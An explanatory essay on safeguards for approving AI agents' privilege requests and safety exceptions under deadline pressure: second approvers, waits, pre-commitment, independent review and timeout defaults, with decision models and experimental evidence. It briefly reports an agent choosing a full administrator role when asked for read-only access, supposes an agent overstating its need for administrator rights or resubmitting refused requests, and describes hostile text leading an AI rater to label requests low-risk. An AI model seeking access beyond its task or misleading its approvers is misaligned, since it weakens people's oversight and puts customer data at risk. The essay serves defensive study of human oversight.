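# Procedural safeguards for high-stakes decisions on AI requests under deadline pressure

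## The decision and the four procedures

Organisations that use artificial intelligence must regularly decide whether to let an AI system do more than before, or whether to let work go ahead when it has not met a safety rule. They often face a deadline. Four procedures are meant to protect these decisions: requiring a second person to agree, waiting a fixed time, writing down the limits in advance, and having someone with no stake in the outcome examine the question. All four are older than AI, and were developed by banks, armies and auditors for vaults, warheads and company accounts.

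In an invented case, a software company plans to release a new version of its billing product at 9 a.m. At 6:40 the evening before, an AI agent that has spent the day moving customer records into a new format reports that the last step keeps failing. Its account can read the production system (the live one customers use) but cannot change how it works. The agent asks for administrator rights and says it cannot finish without them. One engineer on duty can grant them, and her manager has gone home.

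### What the engineer has to decide

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task step by step, using the result of each action to choose the next. It acts through tools that let it do things such as run a command or edit a file, and each action runs under an account whose permissions determine whether it succeeds. Companies bundle permissions into roles. A read-only role can look up an invoice, while an administrator role can delete every invoice, switch off the backups and assign more roles. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, sorts an agent's actions into three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run on their own, medium-risk actions run while an operator is notified, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for a person's explicit approval. Granting administrator rights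 to a production system clearly belongs in the third tier.

Agents sometimes ask for more access than they need. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent at the company that was asked to set up read-only access to billing data and chose a role with full administrative control of the account. An automated check stopped it. Anthropic now lets that check replace most permission prompts by default, but it recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, so a human should still answer the engineer's question.

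She is the approver, the person who decides the request. The request is for a privilege change, which gives an AI system access or authority it did not have before. A safety exception, also called a waiver, is permission to go ahead with work that has not met a safety rule, test or limit. Suppose the company requires every agent to rehearse on a copy of the database before it touches the live one, and the rehearsal would run until noon. Skipping it would require a safety exception. A single hurried approval may grant both a privilege change and a safety exception. After a privilege change, the agent keeps its new rights until somebody removes them, and can use them for purposes nobody had in mind at the time. An exception formally covers one release, but the next team to run late can cite it as a precedent.

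Privileges can also change without anyone deciding to change them. In December 2025 a fault interrupted AWS Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one region. The *Financial Times* blamed an AI coding tool, Kiro. Amazon rejected that account and blamed a misconfigured role. A spokesperson told The Stack, a trade publication, that an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected. If Amazon is right, the role already had the excess permissions when the work began, so a procedure that covers only explicit requests would not have applied. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for production access, which in effect requires a second approver.

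AI can have more than one role in the engineer's decision. In the opening case it makes the request and supplies much of the evidence. AWS advises that a reviewer should see the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and the agent's past actions, and at least the reasoning is the agent's own account of itself. AI may also advise the approver, if a second system summarises the request and labels it low-risk. That system may not be independent of the requester. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns against relying on a language model that has read the same untrusted material as the request it is rating, because hostile text in that material could lead it to mark the request as low-risk. AWS recommends using fixed rules to classify requests instead. Finally, AI may be the subject of the exception, as when the waived rehearsal is a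 test of the agent itself, or when a laboratory wants to release a model before its safety tests have finished.

Automation bias and approval fatigue weaken an approver's attention before any deadline does. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or trust its silence, without enough checking. The engineer shows this bias if she accepts the "low-risk" label without checking it, or assumes that the command must be harmless because no warning appeared. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when a person has to approve many mostly harmless requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes users who clicked "approve" so often that they stopped looking closely. If the engineer has approved forty requests since lunch, the next one will look much like the others. Claude Code users approve 97% of its prompts, but a high approval rate alone does not prove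 carelessness, since most requests should be approved. The miss rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a reviewer lets through, is more informative.

### A second approver

The two-person rule requires two authorised people to agree before an action can happen. It guards against one person's error or bad faith. Under this rule, the engineer could not grant administrator rights until a colleague had also reviewed the request and agreed.

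In *Two-Person Control*, a history from Sandia National Laboratories, Pedersen (2017) found that the practice was used to protect money long before it was used for nuclear weapons. In 1855 a British railway was shipping gold in safes with two different locks and keeping keys at separate places along the route, but thieves with inside help copied both keys. In 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association advised that two people be present whenever a safe-deposit vault was opened or closed, mainly because it worried that customers would sue over missing property. Banks now use the term "segregation of duties." The FDIC, the US deposit insurer, gives two reasons for it in its *Risk Management Manual of Examination Policies* (2004) for bank examiners: one person's work serves as proof of another's accuracy, and fraud becomes much less likely.

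The earliest American military document Pedersen found is President Kennedy's June 1962 memorandum on electronic locks for nuclear weapons held by NATO members. The list of dangers the locks should guard against, drawn up by Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, included "an individual psychotic" and unauthorised use by American or allied forces during high tension or combat, so pressure on otherwise reliable people was a concern from early on. Changing the code on some of these locks took two men, each entering half.

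The US Air Force has since defined who counts as a second person. Its *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) requires each member of the pair to know the safety requirements of the task and be able to detect an incorrect act promptly. By that standard, even a senior colleague would not qualify to check a database command they cannot read. The stated aim has also become more modest. *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) aimed to ensure that a lone individual "cannot" perform an unauthorised act, but by 2020 the aim was to minimise and detect opportunities to do so.

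The US National Security Agency (NSA) publicly began work on a two-person rule for computing after Edward Snowden, a contractor there, took a large store of classified documents. On 18 June 2013 the agency's director, Keith Alexander, told the House Select Intelligence Committee that the rule would cover system administrators, the staff who run and configure its networks. *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier, relayed Alexander's later account that server rooms were now locked and could be entered only by a team of two, and that the change would take time because there were some 15,000 sites to fix. In August 2016, three years after the announcement, the Department of Defense Inspector General found that the NSA had only partially implemented two-person control over its data centres and machine rooms. The auditors saw unlocked server racks at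 three of the four sites they visited. The agency had also failed to cut the number of people with privileged access, which it had promised separately as part of the same campaign. Such a delay at an agency with every reason to act is grounds for not assuming that an announced rule is in force.

Approving a change is also different from checking it. Pedersen describes an experimental system by Potter, Bellovin and Nieh in which two administrators separately make the same change, each on a copy of the system, and it takes effect only if the results match. When the researchers asked users to plant back doors (hidden ways into the system), no two users built the same one, and the system detected all of them. Two administrators who agreed beforehand on the same back door would have escaped detection. For the engineer, the equivalent would be a colleague who works out which permission the failing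 step needs without first seeing what the agent requested. This takes longer than clicking to approve, but it is probably a much better safeguard.

A second approver cannot remove pressure that affects both approvers. In Belfast in 2004, robbers threatened the families of two Northern Bank officials who held keys to its vault, and the officials let them in. Most security advice treats collusion as the main weakness of the two-person rule. The US government's catalogue of security controls, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, recommends rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion. A release date is a far milder pressure than a kidnapping, but it also affects both approvers at once without any collusion between them. If the second engineer is on the same team that is behind schedule, her approval adds less assurance than it appears to.

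### A wait, a limit and an outsider

A cooling-off period is a fixed wait between a request and the earliest time it can take effect. It addresses haste, but its effect depends on its length. A one-hour wait at the billing company would leave time to find out why the last step fails, and perhaps to find a narrower fix. A fifteen-hour wait would run past nine o'clock, which would amount to refusing the request for this release, whatever the engineer thought of it.

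One precedent for a mandatory wait is the bank's time lock, which keeps a vault shut until a preset hour even for someone with the right combination. The bankers' committee of 1904 wanted a second person to confirm the hour. The lock makes it pointless to pressure the clerk, who cannot open the vault early, though it does not make anyone think harder. A wait that no one present can shorten would likewise make it pointless for a team to plead with the engineer.

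The time lock is also an early form of pre-commitment, which means deciding before the pressure comes which conditions will lead to which decision. This guards against standards that loosen as a deadline approaches. Nobody at the billing company would have agreed on Monday that an agent should become administrator of the live system the night before a release. By Thursday evening, with one step left, the same people may find it reasonable. A pre-commitment written on Monday might be that no agent receives administrator rights in the last day before a release, and that the old version stays up if the records are not ready by six. Such a rule takes no time to apply at twenty to seven. However, the people who write it have to guess what the evening will look like, and if the rule fits badly, people may be tempted to make an exception. The Air Force partly addresses this by marking requirements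 for wings and units with a code for the level of authority that may waive them, so the person who wants a waiver cannot choose who grants it.

Pre-commitment can also mean approving operations in advance. AWS describes standing grants, where a reviewer approves a type of operation once and later operations that match it go through without another review. It recommends tying each grant to a specific command or resource, excluding higher-risk operations or having someone reconfirm them at set intervals, and never approving a whole class of operations without limits. The engineer could apply the same idea to the request by granting only the missing permission, on one table, for one hour.

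Independent review is examination by someone who does not answer to the people who want the decision. It guards against reviewers who have a stake in the outcome. At the billing company, the reviewer might be a security engineer in another department who is not judged on release dates. Auditing is a familiar example. After Arthur Andersen's poor audits of Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required American public companies to obtain an independent audit of their internal controls. Andersen was an outside firm, but its clients paid its fees, so it had a reason to please them and was not independent in this sense. Casinos combine independence with the two-person rule. Pedersen reports that the people who count the money come from unrelated organisations, often a cashier and a member of the state's gaming commission. But a reviewer from elsewhere has to learn the case before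 judging it, and there may be little time for that on the evening before a release.

### Real deadlines, imposed deadlines and silence

How much harm these delays do depends on what happens at nine o'clock. A deadline is real when harm will come at a time nobody can reschedule, as when an intruder is copying customer data and only a change of settings will stop it. Many deadlines come from a schedule that people chose and can change, though with some consequences. Others rest only on the requester's word. The billing company's nine o'clock deadline comes from a schedule, and missing it would cause some embarrassment and perhaps lose some sales. The agent's claim that it cannot finish without administrator rights rests only on its word, but the engineer can test it by asking which command fails and which permission is missing.

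Rules for dangerous settings make allowances for real emergencies but not for other deadlines. Under the US control catalogue, organisations should weigh the risks of dual authorisation where public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. The Air Force permits departures from its two-person requirement in an emergency that immediately threatens people or the security of a weapon. It does not count war plan exercises as emergencies, even though they involve time limits and commanders who want results. Few software teams have a comparable written rule about release dates, though one sentence would be enough.

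If an approver does not answer in time, the default at timeout determines whether the action stops (the system fails closed) or proceeds (it fails open). In the setup AWS describes, the agent's workflow pauses until the approval application replies or the time limit expires. If the limit expires, the request goes to a second reviewer or a manager, or the system falls back on a safe default, typically blocking the operation. With a fail-open default, the billing company's agent would get administrator rights without approval, because the engineer was at dinner and did not answer.

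Failing closed is usually the safer choice, but it depends on where the danger is. A pilot inside the cockpit can disable the door's entry keypad for up to five minutes, which keeps out a hijacker who has forced a code from the crew. On Germanwings Flight 4U9525 the danger was the co-pilot inside, and five minutes with the captain locked out was enough for him to crash the aircraft. Stopping can also do harm in the billing case. If the agent has already moved half the customer records, blocking the request may leave the live system unusable until somebody acts, which turns a schedule deadline into a real one. The safe default is then to restore the old version, which works only if someone prepared and tested the restoration before the agent began.

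## What simple models predict

The five models below can show when a safeguard should help, when it should have no effect, and which quantity makes the difference. They are very simple, and most of their inputs are illustrative numbers not measured on real approvers, so the comparisons between results matter more than the results themselves.

### Deciding on less evidence

Psychologists often describe a quick choice between two options with the drift-diffusion model. A person collects noisy evidence and keeps a running total, x, which starts at zero. On average the total moves towards the correct answer at a rate v, called the drift, while random noise of size s pushes it up and down. If x reaches an upper limit, +a, the person answers correctly. If noise carries it to the lower limit, −a, first, she answers wrongly. For the engineer at the billing company the two answers are "grant" and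 "refuse", and a is the amount of evidence she wants before she commits herself. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give formulas equivalent to these:

chance of a correct choice = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) · tanh(av/s²)

Here exp is the exponential function, and tanh is a function that climbs from 0 and levels off at 1. When v, s and a are all 1, the engineer is right 88% of the time and takes 0.76 units of time on average. If a deadline makes her halve a to 0.5, she is right 73% of the time and takes 0.23 units on average. Her error rate rises from 12% to 27%, and if a unit is ten minutes, her average time falls from nearly eight minutes to just over two.

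Under the model's assumptions, no other method reaches the same accuracy as this one in less time on average. It is the continuous version of a test that Abraham Wald and George Barnard developed independently during the Second World War. Someone who must answer at a fixed time T is right with probability Φ(v√T/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At T = 0.76 she is right 81% of the time instead of 88%, and she would need a T of about 1.39 to get back to 88%. A fixed time is too long for easy cases and too short for hard ones, which is a reason to let clear requests through quickly and save the time for unclear ones.

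The calculation so far assumes that the engineer starts out neutral. If she expects requests to be harmless, her total starts closer to the "grant" limit. If it starts halfway to that limit, with a = 1, she lets through 36% of harmful requests instead of 12%. If she also halves her limits and the total still starts halfway to "grant", she lets through 54%.

A strong expectation that requests are harmless can remove the need to read them. An engineer who stops at a = 1 decides once she is 88% sure. If 97% of requests are harmless, she is surer than that before she starts reading, so if she counts both kinds of error equally, the efficient policy is to approve without reading. Approval fatigue may therefore be partly a sensible response to the wrong objective. She has a reason to read only if a missed harmful request is far worse than a needless refusal, and she has to feel that difference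 at twenty to seven in the evening.

### Two reviewers who miss the same things

Let m be the miss rate of each of two reviewers, and let r be the correlation between their misses: 0 if one reviewer's miss has no bearing on the other's, 1 if they always miss the same requests. Both miss a harmful request with probability

m² + r · m(1 − m).

With m = 0.4 and r = 0, the chance that both reviewers miss is 0.16, so the second reviewer removes more than half of the misses. With r = 0.5, it is 0.28. r could easily be high when two engineers read the same summary, written by the agent requesting access.

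Correlated errors reduce the benefit of a second reviewer proportionally more when the reviewers are good. Two independent reviewers who each miss 1% of harmful requests would both miss one in 10,000. If their errors are correlated at r = 0.5, they both miss about one in 200, which is half as many as one reviewer would miss alone.

Nuclear engineers have used the same equation for decades to estimate how likely a second human action is to fail once a first has failed. Their 1983 handbook sets r at 1/20, 1/7 or 1/2 for low, moderate or high dependence. Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that these values never had a documented basis and that the handbook itself recommended revising them. They estimated r from the errors of student operators starting up a simulated reactor, and got values from 0.2 to 1.0 for eight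 pairs of actions. Each estimate rests on one or two double failures in at most 16 trials, and both actions in a pair came from one operator's run through a procedure, so the estimates are weak evidence about dependence between two colleagues. In a preliminary regression, dependence was lower when the two actions were in different parts of the control display. If the same holds for reviewers, that would be a reason to give the second reviewer a different view of the request.

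The formula treats m, each reviewer's miss rate, as fixed, but people may check less carefully when they know that somebody else is checking. If m rises from 0.4 to 0.63, two independent reviewers miss 0.63² ≈ 0.40, the same as one careful reviewer working alone. If their misses are correlated with r = 0.5, the second reviewer stops helping once m reaches about 0.52, and at 0.63 the pair misses 51%, compared with 40% for one careful reviewer.

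Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, derives this kind of slackening from self-interest. Each of n people guarding a system chooses how carefully to watch. Watching takes effort, and everyone suffers the same punishment if an error gets past all of them. In equilibrium each person's miss rate rises with n, because the others have already reduced the danger. The lower the miss rate, the more effort each further reduction takes. Cheng measures how steeply this marginal effort rises with an elasticity, its percentage change for each 1% change in the miss rate. Adding people makes the team more reliable if the elasticity is above 1 (ignoring its sign) and less reliable if it is below 1.

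At exactly 1, the team's total misses do not change, which is how 0.4 becomes 0.63. This case arises if each extra minute of checking has the same chance of finding a problem not yet found, and if the burden of checking is just the time it takes. Two reviewers then split the time that one would have spent.

This result depends on the reviewers sharing the punishment for a miss. If the company instead holds each reviewer responsible for her own misses, for example by planting known bad requests and scoring reviewers separately, each has as much reason to look as she would alone. The figure for the pair then returns to 0.16 if their misses are independent.

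Cheng wrote in support of the political scientist Scott Sagan, who had argued that adding guards at nuclear sites could reduce security. Bunn replied in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* that such arguments show only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, and don't rule out a substantial benefit from more guards. That seems right for approvers too. Slackening has to be severe to cancel the whole benefit of more approvers when r is low, but much milder slackening is enough when r is high.

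### Asking again

A second approver also refuses more harmless requests, and an agent can resubmit a request after a refusal. Suppose an approver wrongly approves a particular harmful request 10% of the time, and the agent submits it five times. If the answers are independent, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. After ten attempts it is 65%. Keeping the chance at 10% over five attempts would require an error rate of about 2% per attempt. A program can retry with almost no effort, while a person who keeps asking has to face an increasingly irritated colleague.

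Medical statisticians have studied the same problem for more than half a century. By convention, researchers call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. That 5% limit on false alarms applies to a single test, but a trial's organisers may look at the data several times while patients are still joining. The textbook chapter *Error control* reports a simulation of 500,000 studies of a treatment with no effect. With five looks at the 5% level, 14% of the studies produced at least one false alarm. The rate would have been 23% if the five tests had been independent, but each look included the data from the earlier ones. With no limit on the number of looks, the false-alarm rate can reach 100%, according to *Always Valid Inference* (2015).

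Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, describe a simulated trial in which a useless treatment looked effective partway through. About 40% of the way through, with 143 patients in each group, 45 had done well in one group and 29 in the other, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.042). At the end the gap was still 16 patients, but the groups were much larger and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.212). Anyone who had stopped at the first significant result would have adopted a treatment that does nothing.

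The remedy is to fix stopping boundaries before the trial starts. Researchers know roughly how the results of successive looks will be correlated, so they can choose thresholds that keep the total chance of crossing any of them by luck at 5%. Ciolino and colleagues compare three versions for five evenly spaced looks. Pocock's uses the same threshold every time, about p < 0.016. Peto's requires p < 0.001 at the first four looks and p < 0.05 at the last. The O'Brien–Fleming version is very strict early on and relaxes to about 0.04 at the end, so weak early evidence almost never stops a trial. A later refinement, the alpha-spending function, sets how much of the 5% can be used as data accumulate, which lets researchers change the dates of the looks.

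The protection requires only a slightly larger maximum sample. In one set of simulations in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, O'Brien–Fleming boundaries with one interim look raised the maximum from 500 per group to between 502 and 519. Adoption was still slow. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) recounts that McPherson published a simple table of corrected thresholds in 1974, but American and European regulators endorsed boundaries fixed in advance only in 1998.

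Stopping boundaries are a loose form of pre-commitment, because the total risk of error is fixed but there is some room for judgement about how to stay within it. An independent board usually reviews a trial's interim results, and Ciolino and colleagues say that it should generally treat the boundaries as guidance and weigh them with everything else. The MRC Biostatistics Unit at Cambridge noted in its comments on draft guidance for adaptive trials that the guidance does not require strict adherence to the planned rule, provided that error rates stay under control.

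Unlike a trial, which gathers new data between looks, a reworded request may contain nothing new. A simpler rule would probably be enough for the engineer's company. It could reconsider a refused request only if the request came with new evidence and the earlier refusal attached. Five submissions of the same case would then count as one, and the chance of wrongly approving it would stay at 10%.

### When waiting pays

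Let p be the chance that a request is harmful, d the increase in the chance of catching the harm if the decision waits, L the loss if nobody catches it, and D the cost of the delay. Waiting pays if

p · d · L > D.

The term d is awkward because it depends on what people do during the wait. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on whether AI saves time, models checking as a search. If a defect is present, the chance of finding it within V minutes of checking is 1 − exp(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find. If nobody checks, V and the chance of finding the defect are both zero.

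Say κ is 20 minutes and the engineer has already spent five minutes on the request, which gives her a 22% chance of having found a problem if there is one. During a one-hour wait, a colleague spends another 20 minutes on it and the chance rises to 71%, so d is 0.49. If one such request in a hundred would cause a million dollars of damage, that hour is worth about $4,900. An overnight wait in which everyone goes home has a d near zero, because a problem would be caught only by luck, such as a warning arriving from another company. D, by contrast, stays small at the billing company until nine o'clock and then jumps. A short wait with somebody assigned to review the request is therefore better under the formula than a long wait with nobody assigned.

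More examination also improves accuracy more for some requests than for others. In the drift-diffusion model with s = 1, doubling the limits from 0.5 to 1 raises accuracy by 15 percentage points when the drift is 1, but by only about 2 points when the evidence is very clear (a drift of 4) or nearly worthless (a drift of 0.1). *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* describes the same pattern in the optimal strategy for someone maximizing reward per hour, who should gather the most evidence when the signal is of middling quality.

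Lijo also works out when to stop checking. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as the chance that a defect remains is above κ/(c − R), where c is the number of minutes lost to a missed defect and R is the number needed to repair one that the checker finds. With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, the threshold is 0.85%, and if defects are rarer than that, no checking is worthwhile. The threshold falls quickly as the stakes rise. If a bad grant of administrator rights would take 1,000 hours to undo, checking is worthwhile as long as at least about one request in 12,000 is harmful.

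A checker who trusts the work too much stops too early. In Lijo's example, someone who believes that defects are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes of checking per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the missed defects are counted. Lijo tested the prediction on an AI reviewer checking AI-written briefs against company filings. When the prompt understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The reviewer also tended to check everything or nothing, whereas Lijo's model predicts a gradual change. The result isn't direct evidence about people, but it is relevant to the billing company's engineer if a second AI system screens her requests.

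### When nobody answers in time

Some requests run out of time because the approvers have too many. Suppose 60 requests an hour reach a team that can review 40 at its normal standard, with its limits at a = 1 and an error rate of 12%. At that standard, a third of the requests get no answer. The team can leave those to the default at timeout, or lower its limits enough to answer all 60, which in the drift-diffusion model means a = 0.78 and an error rate of 17%.

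| What happens to the overload | Harmful requests that go through | Harmless requests that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Fail closed | 8% | 41% |
| Fail open | 41% | 8% |
| Read everything faster | 17% | 17% |

Failing closed on an unanswered request is better when p · L > (1 − p) · B, where B is the loss from blocking a harmless request. At p = 1%, a harmful approval must do more than 99 times as much harm as a needless block. A request for administrator rights over a live billing system probably meets that test, but a request to read a log file probably doesn't, so a single default for all requests is hard to defend. B can also be large, as with the half-moved customer records.

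Failing closed can create a backlog, which the table doesn't show. If the 20 blocked requests come back the next hour, the team faces 80 requests, then 100 the hour after that, and people will look for a way around the queue. Failing open is more dangerous when requests surge, though. At 400 requests an hour, 90% go unread and 91% of the harmful ones go through. An agent stuck in a loop could produce that many without anyone intending it. Under a fail-closed rule, the same surge would stop the work, which would be disruptive but easy to notice.

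### What real data must test

The model assumes that time pressure only moves the limits, and this is the first assumption to check. *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model* describes effects of speed pressure that do not fit it. The model has also succeeded mainly with judgements that take a second or two, such as which way a cloud of dots is moving, whereas reading an access request takes minutes. The drift can also point towards the wrong decision. If the agent's account of itself is misleading, v is negative, and an engineer who studies that account for longer is more likely to be wrong (88% of the time with a = 1, compared with 73% with a = 0.5). Extra time then helps only if it brings in evidence from another source.

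For two reviewers, the unknowns are r and how much m rises when people know they have a partner. The invented counts can be compared with real ones from hospital double checks and from requests judged by both a person and an automated reviewer. An approver who remembers refusing a repeated request may hold firm, which would make 41% too high, or may give in to stop being asked, which would make it too low. For waiting periods, someone needs to record what people do with the time. The overload figures assume that requests time out at random. If complicated requests wait longest and are also the most likely to be harmful, failing open is worse than the table shows.

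All five models also assume that people follow the procedure. If two independent reviewers each miss 40% of the harmful requests they review, but the second reviews nothing on half of the busy evenings, together they miss 28% of harmful requests across all busy evenings. They would miss the same share if both always looked but their misses had a correlation of 0.5.

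## Experiments on deciding against the clock, with and without AI advice

In the drift-diffusion model, time pressure only makes people decide on less evidence. In experiments, it also changes which evidence they read and how they compare options, and it makes them overlook things outside the task. They also tend to give AI advice more weight, which sometimes makes their decisions worse and sometimes better.

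### Deciding alone

John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson tracked how time pressure changes the way people make decisions in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (1988). Participants chose between gambles whose payoffs and probabilities were hidden in a grid of boxes on a computer screen. A box opened only while the cursor was on it, so the researchers could see what people read, in what order and for how long. With 25 seconds for each choice, people mainly read faster and became slightly more selective. With 15 seconds, they also narrowed their reading to the most important information and tended to switch from judging one gamble at a time to comparing all the gambles on one feature before going on to the next.

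The change of method can be sensible. In the paper's simulations, weighing every feature of every option gave the best choices when there was time to finish. When time ran out partway, a cruder rule that discards any option falling short on the most important feature did better. An engineer short of time might similarly decide on an access request by checking one thing. Whether this is safe depends on what she checks. If she checks only whether the grant would let the release go ahead, she will approve almost anything.

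Hurry can also affect how people respond to a problem outside their task. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), John Darley and Daniel Batson sent students at a Princeton seminary, one at a time, to give a short talk in another building. On the way, each student passed a man working for the researchers, who was slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Five of the eight students told they had a few minutes to spare offered some kind of help, as did ten of the 22 told that the assistant was ready for them, and only one of the ten told they were late. Some of the students were about to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, but this made no statistically significant difference. The groups were small, so the rates are rough, but the gap is large. Darley and Batson thought that some of the hurried students had noticed the man and felt torn because the experimenter was waiting for them.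 An approver can be in a similar position, since they are chatting with the team that wants the release but not with the customers whose records are at risk.

Doctors are a closer comparison, because they have to judge from a written record. In *Does time pressure have a negative effect on diagnostic accuracy?*, ALQahtani, Rotgans and Mamede (2016) gave senior medical residents at Saudi hospitals eight written cases. After each case, about half of them saw a message that they were behind schedule. According to the review *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?*, which puts the number of participants at 42, those who saw the messages were significantly faster and significantly less accurate. A follow-up, *Factors underlying suboptimal diagnostic performance in physicians under time pressure* (2018), examined why. Physicians under time pressure reported more stress (5.80 against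 4.69) and came up with fewer plausible alternative diagnoses (0.37 against 0.51 on the study's measure). The drop in alternative diagnoses seems the more useful finding for approvers. A hurried engineer may stop at the first innocent explanation of why an agent needs administrator rights, much as a hurried doctor may stop at the first diagnosis that fits.

Other experiments with doctors did not find the same loss of accuracy. In one with 37 residents, which also forms a chapter of Alqahtani's doctoral thesis, the messages about being behind schedule had no effect on accuracy. They had almost no effect on speed either, so the residents probably did not hurry, and the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when they do. In *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, emergency physicians did answer faster under time pressure, but it had no significant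 effect on whether they listed a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, among the possible diagnoses (p = 0.09). There were only about 40 physicians, and about 82% of them listed it, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The review also describes an experiment with 46 emergency physicians and 152 less experienced doctors that did not reproduce the 2016 result. Its "fast" group had less time and imagined working in a busy emergency department.

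Time pressure reduces accuracy more clearly when people have to look something up. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, participants answered clinical questions with three possible answers, first unaided and without a time limit, then with a tool for searching the medical literature. Searching raised the share of correct answers by 29 percentage points, to 65%, under low time pressure, but by only 10 points, to 41%, under high time pressure. A hurried engineer may still recognise a dangerous command she has seen before, but she is less likely to learn much from the access logs or the database documentation.

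### Experts who decide quickly

The main argument for trusting fast decisions comes from the psychologist Gary Klein, who interviewed experienced fire commanders about decisions they had made at fires. They seldom described comparing options. A commander recognised the fire as a familiar kind, thought of the usual response and imagined how it would go in that building. If he saw no problem, he gave the order. Otherwise, he adjusted the plan or thought of another. Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making. On this account, experts don't need time to compare options because the first one they think of is usually workable.

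Chess experiments can show how a person's decision changes with more time, which interviews with commanders about past fires cannot, and a computer can score every move. In *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making*, Jerad Moxley and colleagues (2012) compared the move players favoured when they started thinking with the one they finally chose. Both experts and weaker players chose significantly better moves after the extra thought, on easy and hard problems.

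The two findings are compatible. An expert's first idea can be good enough to act on, and better than a beginner's considered answer, while still being worse than what the expert would have chosen later. Whether to wait then depends on how much harm the delay would do. A fire grows while the commander thinks, so an adequate order now may well be better than an excellent one in ten minutes. The billing company faces no such growing damage between twenty to seven and eight o'clock.

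In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a prominent critic of expert intuition, agreed on two conditions for trusting a quick judgement. The situation must contain regular cues that predict what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice with feedback to learn them. Feeling confident is not good evidence that either condition holds.

An engineer who answers access requests meets these conditions only in part. She may have seen hundreds of requests to read a log file and know at once when one looks odd. Requests for administrator rights on a live system the night before a release are rarer, and the feedback is poor. If she wrongly refuses, somebody complains within minutes, but a bad grant may go unnoticed for months or never cause trouble. Over time she would learn to approve more. The agents also change whenever the company installs a new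 model, so cues she learned on last year's agent may no longer mean the same thing.

### AI advice under a countdown

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which people recruited online prescribed medicines to sick aliens. Each puzzle gave the alien's symptoms and a set of rules linking symptoms to medicines. An AI system recommended a medicine and gave a one-line reason. The researchers set 60% of the recommendations to be the best available, 20% to be correct but inferior, and 20% to be wrong. In the larger of two experiments, with 316 participants, some people worked without a timer, while others saw one timer for the 20-minute session and another that recommended 60 seconds per puzzle.

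When the recommendation appeared together with the puzzle, people without a clock repeated the AI's wrong or inferior answers 41% of the time, and people with a clock did so 59% of the time, a significant increase. Those with a clock also spent 41 seconds on each puzzle instead of 76. Yet their average score, with half a point for an inferior medicine, was nearly the same (0.74 instead of 0.77). Without AI advice, the clock lowered the average score from 0.66 to 0.51, so the advice made up for most of the loss from hurrying.

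Professionals show a milder version of this. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate what percentage of the cells in each of 20 images were tumour cells. The staff first judged the images alone and then, at least two weeks later, judged them again with an AI system's estimate beside them. Half of the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown. Without advice, the staff were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points with no countdown and 15.3 with one. With advice, they were off by 11.7 and 12.2 points, so on average they were more accurate with advice and a countdown than with neither.

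The countdown did make participants rely on the AI more. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same experiment, estimated how much weight participants gave to their own earlier estimate and to the AI's in each final answer. The weights were 0.57 and 0.41 without a countdown, and 0.50 and 0.48 with one. More experienced staff relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident working alone, though by a smaller margin.

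People gave the AI's advice more weight under the countdown, but they did not reverse correct judgements more often. The researchers counted the cases where someone started on the right side of a 25% threshold that matters for DNA testing and moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. There were 19 such cases in 280 judgements with the countdown and 19 in 280 without it. The errors were larger with the countdown, averaging 27.8 points compared with 19.4. The reversal result is less firm than the finding about extra weight, because 19 cases are few and the experiment had no second round without AI to show how often people cross the threshold simply because they are estimating again.

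A test of face recognition has the same weakness. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people saw two photographs for two, five or ten seconds and said whether they showed the same person. They could then change their answer after seeing a facial-recognition system's answer. They changed it on 17.7% of trials after a two-second look and on 14.8% after a ten-second look. Part of that difference arose because shorter looks made people's first answers worse, so the system's answer differed from theirs more often.

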